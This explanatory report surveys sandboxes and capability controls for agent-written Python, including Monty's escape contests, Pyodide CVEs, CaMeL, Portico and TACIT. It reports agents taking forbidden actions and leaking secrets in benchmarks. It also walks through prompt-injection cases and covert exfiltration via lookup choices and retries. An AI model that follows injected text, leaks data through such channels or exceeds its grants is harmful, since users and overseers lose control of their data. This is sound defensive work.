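A host also has to protect its stored snapshots. Monty does not check who made a snapshot, and an altered one could crash the interpreter or request host calls that the original script never made. Pydantic advises hosts to keep snapshots in trusted storage or verify a cryptographic signature before loading them.

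### Objects, modules and directories

Sometimes a host wants to offer an object with several methods rather than a single function. Monty puts a wrapper around the object, with separate allow-lists for its attributes and methods. The lists are empty unless the host fills them. If the shop has a catalogue object that can both look up and change prices, the host can permit only the lookup:

```python
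ClassInstance(catalogue, allowed_methods={'get_price'})
```

If a permitted method returns another object, the script gets an error unless the host has set a policy for that object too. Access therefore does not spread from one object to the next the way it can between modules under RestrictedPython. The methods run on the host with its full authority, so a carelessly written one can still do harm.

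Monty handles imports in a similar way. A script can import only the standard modules that Monty itself implements, modules that the host offers, and Python files in directories the script can already read. Monty runs these files as guest code, with the same access as the script.

For scripts that need a file system, the host can mount a directory under a virtual path, much as a WASI host opens a directory in advance. For example, the host could mount `/srv/job-17/in` as `/in` for reading and `/srv/job-17/out` as `/out` for writing. A third mode, called overlay, keeps the script's changes in memory and leaves the real files unchanged.

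The interpreter performs no file operations itself. It pauses and describes the operation it needs to a separate component on the host, which carries it out relative to the mounted directory. This component resolves any `..` in a path before it touches the file system. It rejects symbolic links that contain an absolute path, even if they lead back into the same directory, and in overlay mode it rejects all symbolic links.

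### The clock and random numbers

Pydantic describes the time of day as "a weak capability, but it is one". A script cannot change anything by reading the clock, but it can time its operations, as a Spectre attack does. Reading the clock or using random numbers can also make a script's results differ between runs, which makes it harder to test.

By default a Monty script can do both. The host can fix the time and the starting point of the random numbers when it opens a session:

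```python
pool.checkout(os_policy={
    'datetime': datetime(2026, 11, 2, 9, 0),
    'random_start': {'seed': 42},
})
```

Fixing the time also stops the timers that programs use to measure short intervals. The timer for a script's own processor use shows zero unless the host turns it on.

The script can still sleep, but by default Monty silently caps each sleep at ten seconds. A script written to wait an hour before checking something will therefore check it after ten seconds.

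### Worker processes

Between May and August 2026, Pydantic moved Monty out of the host's process. The Python and JavaScript packages for servers now run each session in a worker subprocess, taken from a pool that the host keeps ready. If a script crashes the interpreter, only that worker stops, and the pool replaces it. In *Monty*, Pydantic reports its own measurement of 0.8 milliseconds to start a new session from such a pool.

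Workers start with an empty environment, so they do not receive the host's environment variables, where many programs keep passwords and access tokens. The host also treats every message from a worker as untrusted, in case a script has taken over the worker.

These measures fall short of OS-level isolation. Monty uses no container, system-call filter or virtual machine, so an attacker who took over a worker could normally read the files of the user who started it. The attacker might also see other people's data, because the pool reuses each local worker for up to 1,000 sessions by default. Pydantic advises hosts whose users do not trust each other to set that limit to one.

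A host can also run the workers on a different machine, so that code escaping the sandbox reaches that machine and not the one with the agent and its keys. The protocol also allows a remote worker that, instead of Monty, runs standard Python with no language-level sandbox and depends on a container or virtual machine for protection. The host's developers have to know which kind of worker they are connecting to.

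### Resource limits and their gaps

Monty can limit memory, time, nested function calls and exchanges with the host. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* gives the defaults and describes what each limit leaves out:

| Limit | Default | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | None | Memory that the worker gets by other routes, and data that the host stores for the script |
| Execution time per run | None | Compiling the script and waiting for the host |
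| Execution time between host calls | None | Loops that keep calling the host, since each answer restarts the clock |
| Deadline in real time | None for local workers | The same loops, for the same reason |
| Calls to the host | 1,000 per session | How long each call takes |
| Depth of nested function calls | 1,000 | Some built-in operations, which have a separate, lower limit |

With these defaults, `while True: pass` runs forever in a local worker. The order-report host prevents this with a one-second execution limit and a ten-second deadline. It needs the deadline because the interpreter checks the execution limit only at certain points, so a long built-in operation can overrun it. The host kills any worker that misses the deadline. It also needs the execution limit, which covers the whole run, because a script that keeps calling `get_price` would restart the deadline with every answer.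 Pydantic's paid hosting service sets much tighter limits of 50 milliseconds of processor time per run and 20 MiB of memory per session, according to Pydantic's *Agent Sandboxes*.

Monty can block some excessive operations before they use any memory. For example, `'x' * 10**12` would create a string of a trillion characters. Monty calculates the size first and blocks the operation if the host has set a memory limit.

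A time or memory limit can interrupt the interpreter halfway through an operation and leave its memory inconsistent. The host should then discard the session, but Monty does not do this automatically and will keep accepting code in it.

In an outside test in May, Willison (2026, *pydantic-monty investigation*) had the coding agent Claude Code examine Monty and reported that the main limits "appear to work as advertised". Pydantic has since redesigned several of those limits, including how Monty measures memory.

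### Three public attempts to break out

Pydantic has tested Monty by paying people to escape from it. In the first two rounds, anyone could send Python code to a server that ran it in Monty with no other sandbox around it. The goal was to read a secret that Pydantic had placed on the server.

The first round, in April 2026, offered $5,000. Pydantic counted almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 IP addresses. Within 48 hours, Owen Kwan of Veria Labs ran his own code on the server and read the secret by exploiting a memory error in which the interpreter kept using an object after freeing it. Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16.

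Rust normally prevents this kind of error, which is one reason Pydantic uses it. But programmers can mark parts of a Rust program as `unsafe` and take responsibility for memory safety there. Monty had a few such parts. Pydantic had written down the conditions that made them safe, but had not considered that a faulty garbage collector, which frees objects the script no longer needs, could break those conditions. The collector did have faults, and because it was also part of the trusted base, reviewing only the `unsafe` code would not have been enough.

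Several of the escapes from RestrictedPython and smolagents depended on attributes or modules that the sandbox had failed to block. The winning attack on Monty instead needed a memory error in the interpreter, much as an escape from WebAssembly needs a bug in the compiler or runtime. This difference fits the claim that separate values close off introspection, although one attack cannot prove it.

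Pydantic paid another 300 dollars to Stanislav Fort of AISLE for finding a weakness in the contest server's virtual file system. Someone had written to a fake secret file, and other contestants read it and thought they had won, but the real secret was not exposed. Pydantic blamed a badly designed interface for virtual files, which the interface's author then misused when he built the server.

Round 2 began at the end of May with a $10,000 prize. Prefect and Hugging Face, which both use Monty in their products, helped fund it. Prefect develops FastMCP, whose code mode runs on Monty by default, and chose the interpreter because it runs inside an application without extra infrastructure. In Pydantic's announcement, Prefect also named the drawback: "Embedded also means a sandbox escape is a host compromise." An attacker who escapes an embedded interpreter is inside the application, with access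 to its data and keys.

Nobody escaped the sandbox in round 2, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*. Contestants reported crashes and problems with resource limits, but the rules offered no money for those.

Round 3 ran in August with a prize of up to $20,000. It used remote workers, and for the first time Pydantic also offered money for crashing the server that managed the workers or for reaching files outside a mounted directory. On its later product page, Pydantic mentions the round but gives no result. The company had planned to release version 1 of Monty afterwards, and by 24 November Monty had reached version 1.7.0, which Pydantic (2026) labelled stable for production use. This suggests that Pydantic knew of no unfixed escape, though someone may still have won a prize. Pydantic now runs a continuous bounty programme.

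A winning escape proves that a flaw existed and gets it fixed. A round without a winner is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that nobody reported an escape for that prize, in that time, against that version. Someone could have found one and kept it for later use or sold it for more than the prize. The number of requests adds little, because a million of them may be variations on a few ideas. Pydantic acknowledged before round 2 that 1.5 million requests had not covered everything an attacker might try.

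The first two rounds also left out much of what a real host does, because contestants supplied the answers to host calls themselves instead of calling functions connected to a company's data. Pydantic has released version 1 and several updates since round 2 ended, so that round's result is not evidence about the code added later.

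## Running standard Python inside WebAssembly

A host can run the whole standard Python interpreter as a WebAssembly guest instead of restricting the language or writing a new interpreter. RestrictedPython has to stop a script from following references from one object to another because they may lead to the host's secrets. Inside WebAssembly, those references stay within the guest's memory, which holds only the interpreter, its modules and the script's data.

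This also deals with Stinner's objection about flaws in CPython's C code. A script that exploits such a flaw takes over the interpreter, but the interpreter can still call only the functions the host linked to it. CPython is no longer part of the trusted base, which consists of the WebAssembly runtime and the host functions.

How much this protects the host depends on what the interpreter imports, and three available builds differ widely:

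| Build | What loads it | What it imports | What limits a script |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPython for WASI | A WebAssembly runtime such as Wasmtime | Standard WASI functions | The host's WASI grants |
| MicroPython, in Willison's package | Wasmtime, called from Python | WASI functions and a link to chosen host functions | The host's grants and functions |
| Pyodide | A JavaScript engine | JavaScript functions, including a general bridge | Whatever the JavaScript runtime allows |

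### CPython compiled for WASI

CPython has supported WASI since Python 3.11, according to Cannon's *PEP 816* (2025), which sets out the WASI version each Python release targets. From Python 3.13 on, a failure on WASI blocks a release, and developers should repair any breakage in the main branch within 24 hours (snarky.ca, *State of WASI support for CPython*, 2024).

A WebAssembly host also doesn't need the audit that RestrictedPython's maintainers carry out for every Python release. New syntax, such as the lazy import in Python 3.15, may change how Python loads modules, but Python still has to read them from the same directories through the same WASI functions.

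With the WASI grants described earlier, the order report can open its two files by name, as `/in/orders.csv` and `/out/report.txt`. The host must also grant read-only access to one more directory, for Python's standard library.

The price lookup is harder because a standard build imports only WASI functions and so cannot call `get_price`. On an ordinary computer, Python could load a C extension at runtime. WASI had no such dynamic linking in April 2025, when Cannon (2025), in *Python Enhancement Proposals (PEPs) for WASI*, expected that installers like pip might be unable to use WASI packages as they are. The host can write the prices into a second input file, which suits a short price list, or compile its own interpreter with `get_price` among the imports.

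### MicroPython with host functions

Simon Willison, who develops the data publishing tool Datasette, compiled his own interpreter so that plugins and agents could run code inside his Python applications without access to unapproved files or the network. He also wanted users to be able to install everything with a single Python package. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes the result, an alpha release called `micropython-wasm`.

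MicroPython is a small implementation of Python 3 for microcontrollers, with only part of the standard library. Willison's build is a 362 KB WebAssembly file that runs in Wasmtime. It includes 78 lines of C that let a script call functions the host exposes, such as `get_price`.

The build originally started the interpreter, ran one piece of code and stopped. An agent often needs its variables to survive from one step to the next, so Willison turned the arrangement around:

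1. The host starts the guest in a separate thread, and a small loop in the guest calls a host function to ask for code.
2. The host function waits until the agent has written something, then returns it.
3. The guest runs the code with `eval()` and reports the result through another host function.
4. The loop asks for more code, and the interpreter keeps its variables.

Anything one script leaves in memory is available to the next, so a host should not share a session between users.

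Willison limits running time with fuel, using a default of 20 million units, but he finds the units hard to reason about and is not confident in that number.

Coding agents wrote most of the package, including the C. Willison says he is no C programmer, though he read the code, had two models explain it and tested it heavily. He argues that if the C is badly flawed, the worst outcome is an exception from WebAssembly. This is nearly right, but a flaw can also corrupt the interpreter or produce a wrong total. Because the C is guest code, a flaw in it cannot by itself give a script access that the host did not grant. His argument does not cover the host functions that the C code calls.

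Willison also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not succeeded when he wrote the post. That is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, for the same reason that a hacking contest with no winner is. He does not recommend the package to anyone unwilling to take a significant risk, and he hopes that companies with professional security teams will build and publish their own versions.

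### Pyodide and its bridge to JavaScript

Pyodide is CPython compiled with Emscripten, a toolchain that turns C programs into a combination of WebAssembly and JavaScript. It can run many more existing packages than the WASI build, including many with C extensions. *PEP 818* (Chatham, 2025), a draft proposal to bring part of Pyodide into standard Python, reports over a billion download requests for Pyodide in 2025.

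Python running in a web page has to call JavaScript to do things like display a chart or react to a click. Pyodide provides a bridge for this, which Chatham compares to the `os` module that gives Python programs access to an ordinary operating system. Strings and most numbers cross the bridge as copies. For most other JavaScript objects, Python receives a proxy that passes each operation on to the real object, which stays in a table on the JavaScript side.

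That table works much like WASI's table of handles, and the interpreter still cannot read or write JavaScript's memory directly. The weakness is how much access Python is given. According to Pyodide's *JavaScript API*, Python's `js` module gives access by default to `globalThis`, the object that exposes everything the JavaScript runtime offers globally. A host can substitute a smaller object, but this alone does not confine a script, because the bridge also has a function that runs JavaScript source text.

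The same Pyodide file can therefore be well contained in a browser and hardly contained in Node.js, the most common way to run JavaScript on a server. In a browser, JavaScript cannot open the user's files or start programs, so Python cannot either. Node.js by default lets code do anything the user account may do. Chatham's draft describes Pyodide's platform as one of the few "fully sandboxed" ones available to Python, which is fair for the browser but not for Node.js.

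Pyodide's limits on file and network access apply to Python's own functions but not to the bridge to JavaScript, so a quick test on a server can easily mislead a developer. A script that tries to open a server file with `open()` fails because Pyodide has its own file system. Pyodide's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a host on Node.js can mount a real folder into that file system, and that Python's usual network libraries do not work because Pyodide has no sockets.

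### The n8n and Grist advisories

Two products that ran Pyodide on their servers had to change course within a month of each other:

- n8n, a workflow automation platform, disclosed a sandbox bypass in December 2025 that let users who could edit workflows run commands with n8n's own privileges; OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) rates it Critical, at 9.9 out of 10, and version 2.0.0 fixed it by removing the Pyodide-based node.
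- Grist, a spreadsheet program that uses Python for formulas, disclosed in January 2026 that its Pyodide option on Node.js let a malicious document run programs on the server; Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026) scores it at 9.1, and version 1.7.9 fixed it by running Pyodide under Deno, another JavaScript runtime.

According to the Grist advisory in NVD's *CVE-2026-24002 Detail* (2026), the cause was that Pyodide on Node.js "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". The vulnerability did not depend on a memory error in WebAssembly.

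n8n's developers had tried to keep Pyodide. Their changelog for May 2025, reproduced by the package manager Yarn (2025), includes an entry about sandboxing it and preventing JavaScript escapes. The December advisory nevertheless covers every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0.

n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* describes the replacement, which runs native Python on "task runners". For Python, these have to run in external mode, outside the main n8n container. The change broke some existing scripts, because the new node lacks built-in variables that the old one had.

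Native Python in n8n has no WebAssembly boundary, and its language-level sandbox soon failed too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) records an escape in February, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) records another in June. In external mode, both escapes reached the runner's container, which protected the main n8n process. The February advisory describes a High rating as appropriate in that mode.

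### Deno's permissions

Grist's developers kept Pyodide and changed the JavaScript runtime around it. A program in Deno starts with no access to files, the network, environment variables or other programs. The person who launches it grants access with flags, most of which can name a particular resource. For the order report, the command could be:

```text
deno run --no-prompt \
  --allow-read=./pyodide,./job-17/in \
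  --allow-write=./job-17/out \
  run_report.ts
```

The host's JavaScript program, `run_report.ts`, loads Pyodide and passes it the script. If the script uses the bridge to read the payroll file, Deno blocks the read with a `NotCapable` error. Without `--no-prompt`, Deno might instead prompt whoever is at the terminal to allow the access.

Despite the name of that error, these permissions are not capabilities in the sense used here. According to Deno's documentation, all code on a thread has the same privileges, so the Python script can use every permission the JavaScript program has. If `get_price` contacts a price server and the host adds `--allow-net=prices.example.com` to permit this, the script can bypass `get_price` and send that server any request, including one that changes a price.

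The host can prevent this by running Pyodide in a web worker, a separate JavaScript thread that Deno can give fewer permissions. The main program keeps the network access and accepts only one kind of message from the worker, a request for one product's price. It has to check each message because the script may send anything. The script then has the same narrow access that a WebAssembly import would have given it.

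Two permissions effectively remove the sandbox. `--allow-run` lets a script start other programs, which Deno does not restrict, and `--allow-ffi` lets it load native libraries, which can make system calls directly. Deno enforces its rules itself rather than through the operating system, so the sandbox depends on both the JavaScript engine and Deno's own checks being secure. For untrusted code, Deno's documentation recommends adding operating system restrictions and a virtual machine or similar sandbox. The permission flags do not limit time or memory, so the operating system should cap both.

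### Running the script in the user's browser

Pyodide was built mainly for the browser, and an application can send agent-written code to the user's browser instead of running it on a server. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* gives the example of a user who asks for a chart. The model writes Python that draws the chart with the Plotly library, and the server places the code in an HTML page that also loads Pyodide. The user's browser then installs Plotly, runs the code and shows the chart.

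The code runs inside the browser's sandbox on the machine of the person who asked for the chart, so malicious code can't reach the server or its other users. The company also pays for less computing. NVIDIA says this approach is more robust than filters or restricted Python libraries and lighter than containers, but gives no measurements.

NVIDIA also points out that malicious code may fail because a module it needs is missing. This protection is unreliable, since the same post shows how to install packages from PyPI in the page.

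The browser protects the user's computer much better than the user's account. A script that can call JavaScript can do whatever the page is allowed to do, which could include reading the page's contents or sending requests to the application as the logged-in user. An application can reduce this risk by loading Pyodide in a frame from a different site, because browsers keep pages from different sites apart.

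This arrangement suits charts better than the order report. The browser would have to request each price from the server, and a user could alter the script or the total it returns, so the shop would have to check the result before relying on it. An agent that works overnight may have no open browser.

### Interpreters nested in WebAssembly

Some systems run a restricted interpreter inside a WebAssembly guest, which creates two boundaries that protect different things. Akamai's *An AI agent sandbox for agents that write and run code* describes such a product, now in technical preview. Each customer's agent is a WebAssembly program, and the code it writes runs in a restricted Python or JavaScript runtime inside the agent's sandbox.

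Akamai says the isolation "comes from the WebAssembly runtime itself". This is true of the outer boundary, which separates an agent and anything it writes from Akamai's servers and other customers. The inner boundary separates the agent from the code it generates. The agent may have stored memories and connections to approved services, but the generated code has no outbound network access by default.

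If the agent and the generated code run in the same WebAssembly instance, only the restricted runtime enforces the difference in what each may use. An attacker who found a flaw in that runtime could use everything the agent may use, but nothing belonging to another customer. To make WebAssembly enforce this boundary too, the host can run the generated code in a separate instance with its own imports.

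RestrictedPython would also be safer inside CPython on WASI. Its guards could still control which methods a script may call, and a mistake in the policy would expose the files the host had granted to the interpreter, but not the host's memory or the user's other files.

In February 2026 Willison had Claude Code compile an early version of Monty to WebAssembly and called the result a "sandbox-in-a-sandbox". Inside WebAssembly, the memory error that won the April contest would have given an attacker control of only the guest's memory, and the attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the server.

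*Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* (Willison, 2026) presents Monty for the browser both as a WebAssembly module that JavaScript loads directly and as a package that runs inside Pyodide. Code that broke out of Monty in the module could call only the JavaScript functions that the module imports. In the Pyodide version, it would run in an interpreter that has a bridge to everything the page can do.

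## What a granted handle still allows

Even a flawless sandbox does not stop a guest from misusing the functions it is granted. Suppose a host gives a guest a function called `fetch` that downloads any web address. The guest then has open network access. It may also reach pages that outsiders cannot, because the function runs with the host's authority and the host may sit behind the company's firewall. The guest can also use `fetch` to send data out, since whatever it writes into the address reaches the server's owner. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected prompt can still get sensitive data out in a plausible-looking message.

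### Four flows in the order report

The order report has much narrower grants. It has two sources of data, the orders and the prices, and two outlets, the report and the argument it passes to `get_price`. Data can therefore flow in four ways:

| From | To | Intended use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Report | Calculating the total | Copying private details into the report |
| Prices | Report | Calculating the total | Listing confidential prices |
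| Orders | Price lookup | Sending product codes | Sending anything else in the file |
| Prices | Price lookup | None | Showing one supplier another's price |

Suppose the shop adds each customer's name to `orders.csv`, and `get_price` forwards every code to a supplier's server. After a prompt injection, or through a plain mistake, a model could write this loop:

```python
for line in orders:
    product, quantity, customer = line.strip().split(",")
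    total += int(quantity) * get_price(product)
    get_price(customer)
```

The last line looks up the customer's name as if it were a product code. The supplier has no such product and returns an error, but by then it has received the name. The script uses only the handles it was given, so the sandbox does not stop it.

The host can repair this with a narrower function that accepts only known codes:

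```python
def limit_to_catalogue(get_price, catalogue):
    known = frozenset(catalogue)
    def get_known_price(code):
        if code not in known:
            raise ValueError("unknown product code")
        return get_price(code)
    return get_known_price
```

The catalogue has to come from the shop's own records. If the host built it from `orders.csv`, anyone who could write in the product field could add entries to the catalogue. The guest must also have no way to reach the original `get_price` through the new function. In standard Python, unguarded code could reach it by introspection.

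This repair stops accidental leaks but only slows deliberate ones, because the script still chooses which codes to look up. With 1,024 products, each choice can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A 20-letter name at five bits per letter is 100 bits, so the script could leak it in ten lookups. The supplier would need to know how the lookups encode the name, but an attacker who controls both the injected text and the supplier's server could arrange that.

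Removing the flow of information is more reliable than filtering it. The host can delete the names before it passes the orders to the script. The host can also do the file lookups itself, taking the products in alphabetical order, and pass the prices to the script as data. The script can then send information out only through the report.

### Narrowing, revoking and expiring handles

`get_known_price` is an example of narrowing, in which a program makes a weaker handle from a stronger one. Monty's allow-lists for methods do the same for objects. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies narrowing to directories in Haskell, a language whose types record what side effects a program can have. A program with a handle to a directory can derive a handle to one file inside it, and the library rejects any path that leads outside the directory, even through a symbolic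 link. An agent can therefore give a subagent access to one file without involving the host.

A host may also need to take a handle back. It can do so by giving the guest a forwarder, a function that passes calls on to the real one until the host switches it off:

```python
def temporary(function, max_calls):
    calls_left = max_calls
    def forwarder(*arguments):
        nonlocal calls_left
        if calls_left == 0:
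            raise PermissionError("this grant has ended")
        calls_left -= 1
        return function(*arguments)
    def revoke():
        nonlocal calls_left
        calls_left = 0
    return forwarder, revoke
```

The host gives `forwarder` to the guest and keeps `revoke`. If the guest has passed the forwarder to a helper, revoking it cuts off the helper too. Revocation does not interrupt a call that is already running or erase data the guest has already copied.

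The call limit makes the handle expire even if the host never revokes it. A host could use a deadline instead, but a call limit also caps how much data the script can leak. With 50 calls and 1,024 products, the script can send the supplier about 500 bits through its choice of product codes.

### Ending a grant when its purpose ends

Agents working on long tasks often keep access they needed for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws such access.

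With Portico, someone first writes a contract for the task. It lists the files and commands available from the start, further access the agent may request, the events that end this access, and things that are always forbidden. In the main example, an agent must add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests the second file, Portico checks the contract and issues handles tied to that grant. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handles and rejects any later attempt to use them. The agent cannot prolong a grant by claiming that it is still working, because only trusted events count, such as the result of a test that Portico ran.

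The main tests used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B and ran each task five times. Suite A had 17 scenarios with forbidden resources within easy reach. Suite B had 37 coding tasks, many of which needed extra access partway through. Suite C had 14 legitimate tasks surrounded by hostile or misleading material.

| Result | Ordinary sandbox | Portico, starting access only | Portico with temporary grants |
|---|---|---|---|
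| Suite A: runs with a forbidden action | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Suite B: tasks completed | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Suite B: runs that stayed within the contract | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Suite C: tasks completed | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Suite C: runs that stayed within the contract | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The same contract supplied Portico's rules and the standard for scoring the runs, so the zeros show only that Portico enforces its contract. When Santos-Grueiro tested contracts with deliberate mistakes, Portico enforced the mistakes as well.

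To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never ended them. Portico refused all ten attempts to reuse an expired grant, while the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted tests of writing through an old handle, Portico allowed none of the writes and the other version allowed all six. These results follow almost directly from the design, and he describes the write test as a check that the protocol works.

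Ending grants can also keep an agent from finishing its task. In supplementary runs on real Python projects, Portico completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts ended a grant too early or provided no trusted way to renew it, and some models did not ask again. Neither version broke a contract in the main test on real projects, so that test shows no safety benefit from revocation. The study did not measure how long it takes to write a contract.

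### CaMeL's labels on data

Portico would not stop the customer's name from reaching the supplier, because the name leaves through a handle that the script legitimately holds at that moment. The host has to track the data itself to catch this leak.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), does this with a special interpreter. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credited the work to Google DeepMind and welcomed it after two and a half years of little progress on the problem. It works in four steps:

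1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a subset of Python. It never sees the data that the tools return.
2. The interpreter runs the program. If the program has to make sense of free text, for instance to summarise an email, it calls a "quarantined" model that has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and carries the labels over to anything the program computes from it.
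4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a security policy. According to TechSpot, it can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it.

(The literature on CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they describe data and do not carry a right to use a resource.)

The first step alone defeats many attacks. If a customer hides an instruction in the product field, the privileged model never reads it, so the instruction cannot add an action to the program. AgentDojo is a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data agents work with, and its banking part has 144 combinations of task and attack. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that in 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a program written for the user's task would never contain.

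The labels are for the remaining cases, where the program already contains a call that an attacker could misuse. In the order report, the customer's name would have a label showing that it came from `orders.csv`, and a policy could stop `get_price` from receiving private data from that file. But the product code comes from the same file and has the same label, so the policy would also block legitimate lookups. The host would have to label the columns separately or provide a trusted function that checks a code against the catalogue and gives it a new label.

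### What the protection costs in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's original results as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but found much lower performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on the full benchmark, *AutoDojo* (2026) used three of its parts with several models, and Garby and colleagues used the banking part:

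| Test | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| *AutoDojo*, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 26% |
| *AutoDojo*, GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% | 53% |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | None | 18 of 48 (38%) |

Two of these sources presented rival defences, which was a reason to look for weaknesses, but *AutoDojo* is a benchmark and its figures are in the same range. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

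Part of the loss comes from CaMeL's structure. *MetaPermit* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports that many CaMeL runs retrieved the right emails or documents and then stopped without giving an answer or performing the requested action. Both the attack and the user's task fail in such a run, so a low attack success rate overstates how well the system works.

The policies account for another part. Garby and colleagues found that turning them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. They also report that Zhou's Haskell system completed 8 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack section with its policies on, down from 15 with them off. Zhou and colleagues observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". For example, a task that tells an agent to follow the instructions in a file requires it to act on text that an attacker may have written.

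### Gaps in the tracking

Labels protect data only as far as the interpreter tracks it. Garby and colleagues identified two gaps in CaMeL. First, CaMeL relabels variables only in the branch that runs, so a variable left unchanged can reveal which branch ran without being relabeled. Second, CaMeL's retry loop is outside the interpreter, and each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocked it.

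Their alternative is a small programming language with a machine-checked proof that information cannot flow against its labels, apart from what a program reveals by failing to finish. An agent written in it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The language lets a program explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted, and the agent did this because it could not complete the task otherwise. CaMeL's original evaluation had a successful attack of the same kind. Tracking data flow cannot prevent these attacks, because the user's request authorises the flow from the file to the payment.

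CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that all used CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and an orchestrator coordinated them. The user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated this text as untrusted. However, the orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treats every request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its program.

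Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels and keeping the labels when data moves between agents. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the new protocol. The second improvement is tiny, so the constructed example is better evidence that the gap matters. The experiments ran without security policies, so they tested only whether an attacker could change an agent's program.

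An attacker may not need to change the program. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A program that correctly includes a click on a cookie banner can still click on an attacker's fake one. The paper's additional checks could not reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without also disrupting legitimate tasks.

### Separate authority for each argument

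The order report needs a rule that lets product codes from `orders.csv` reach `get_price` but keeps names out. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a general form of this rule, called a typed release. Trusted code checks a value from an untrusted source and approves it for one argument of one tool. For example, a file path from an error log may become the `file_path` argument of an editing tool, but the word "approved" in the same log cannot fill the `approval_state` argument.

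The system, CXI, checks three things before a tool call runs:

- Every sensitive argument has a trusted source or a typed release.
- A trusted check has approved the exact effect of any code, file change or database command in the call.
- The call itself has permission to happen at this point, so that untrusted text cannot trigger a second payment or an endless series of retries.

CXI ties all three approvals to a record of the exact action. Approval for one file change therefore cannot authorise a different change, or the same change in another project.

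In 400 test runs on code repositories, CXI allowed no unauthorised action, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other 169 runs, 73 produced output that CXI could not parse, 61 lacked approval for the proposed effect, and 35 ran with approval but did not solve the task. Santos-Grueiro also tried 20 constructed attacks on CXI and on simplified versions of other approaches. CXI stopped all 20, while a version that set separate permissions for each argument but did not control whether the call should happen stopped 10. The simplified versions were his own approximations, so the results show what each check contributes but do not rank published systems.

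CXI's users still have to get many grants right. The policies for 24 kinds of action covered 149 arguments and needed 141 tests. An audit of the policies produced 18 findings, nine of high severity. The problems included approvals written in ordinary language and releases that did not specify where a value could go. CXI also does not check whether an approved change is a good idea.

### Checking capabilities before the code runs

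CaMeL and CXI check each call when the program is about to make it. A compiler can reject some programs before they run if the language's types record which capabilities each piece of code uses.

TACIT, which Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built for the language Scala 3, protects secret data with a wrapper called `Classified`. A script can apply a function to the data inside, and the result stays wrapped. The compiler accepts only functions that hold no capabilities, so the function cannot write a file or contact a server. If the shop kept its customers' names in a separate file, a script could contain these lines:

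```scala
val names: Classified[String] = readClassified("customers.csv")
names.map(text => text.length)       // accepted
names.map(text => getPrice(text))    // rejected: getPrice uses the network
```

The compiler rejects the last line before the script runs. The host still has to decide what to classify. If it classified all of `orders.csv`, the script could not look up product codes either.

Types can also make handles expire. In TACIT, a script requests a directory handle for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to store the handle or return it from the block. A forwarder would let the script keep the handle but would refuse later calls to it.

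Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 would reveal secrets from a software project. Each model faced 120 combinations of ordinary tasks and injected instructions, plus 11 direct or deceptive requests for the secrets. When `Classified` protected the secrets, neither model leaked anything, and they completed 99.2 and 90.0 percent of the ordinary tasks. When the same secrets were plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked them in 2 of 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11.

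Writing typed programs did little harm to general performance. In simulated customer service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7 percent of software issues with TACIT, compared with 43.3 percent with ordinary tool calls. The compiler rejected at most 8 percent of the customer service programs, and the models usually corrected them in one or two attempts.

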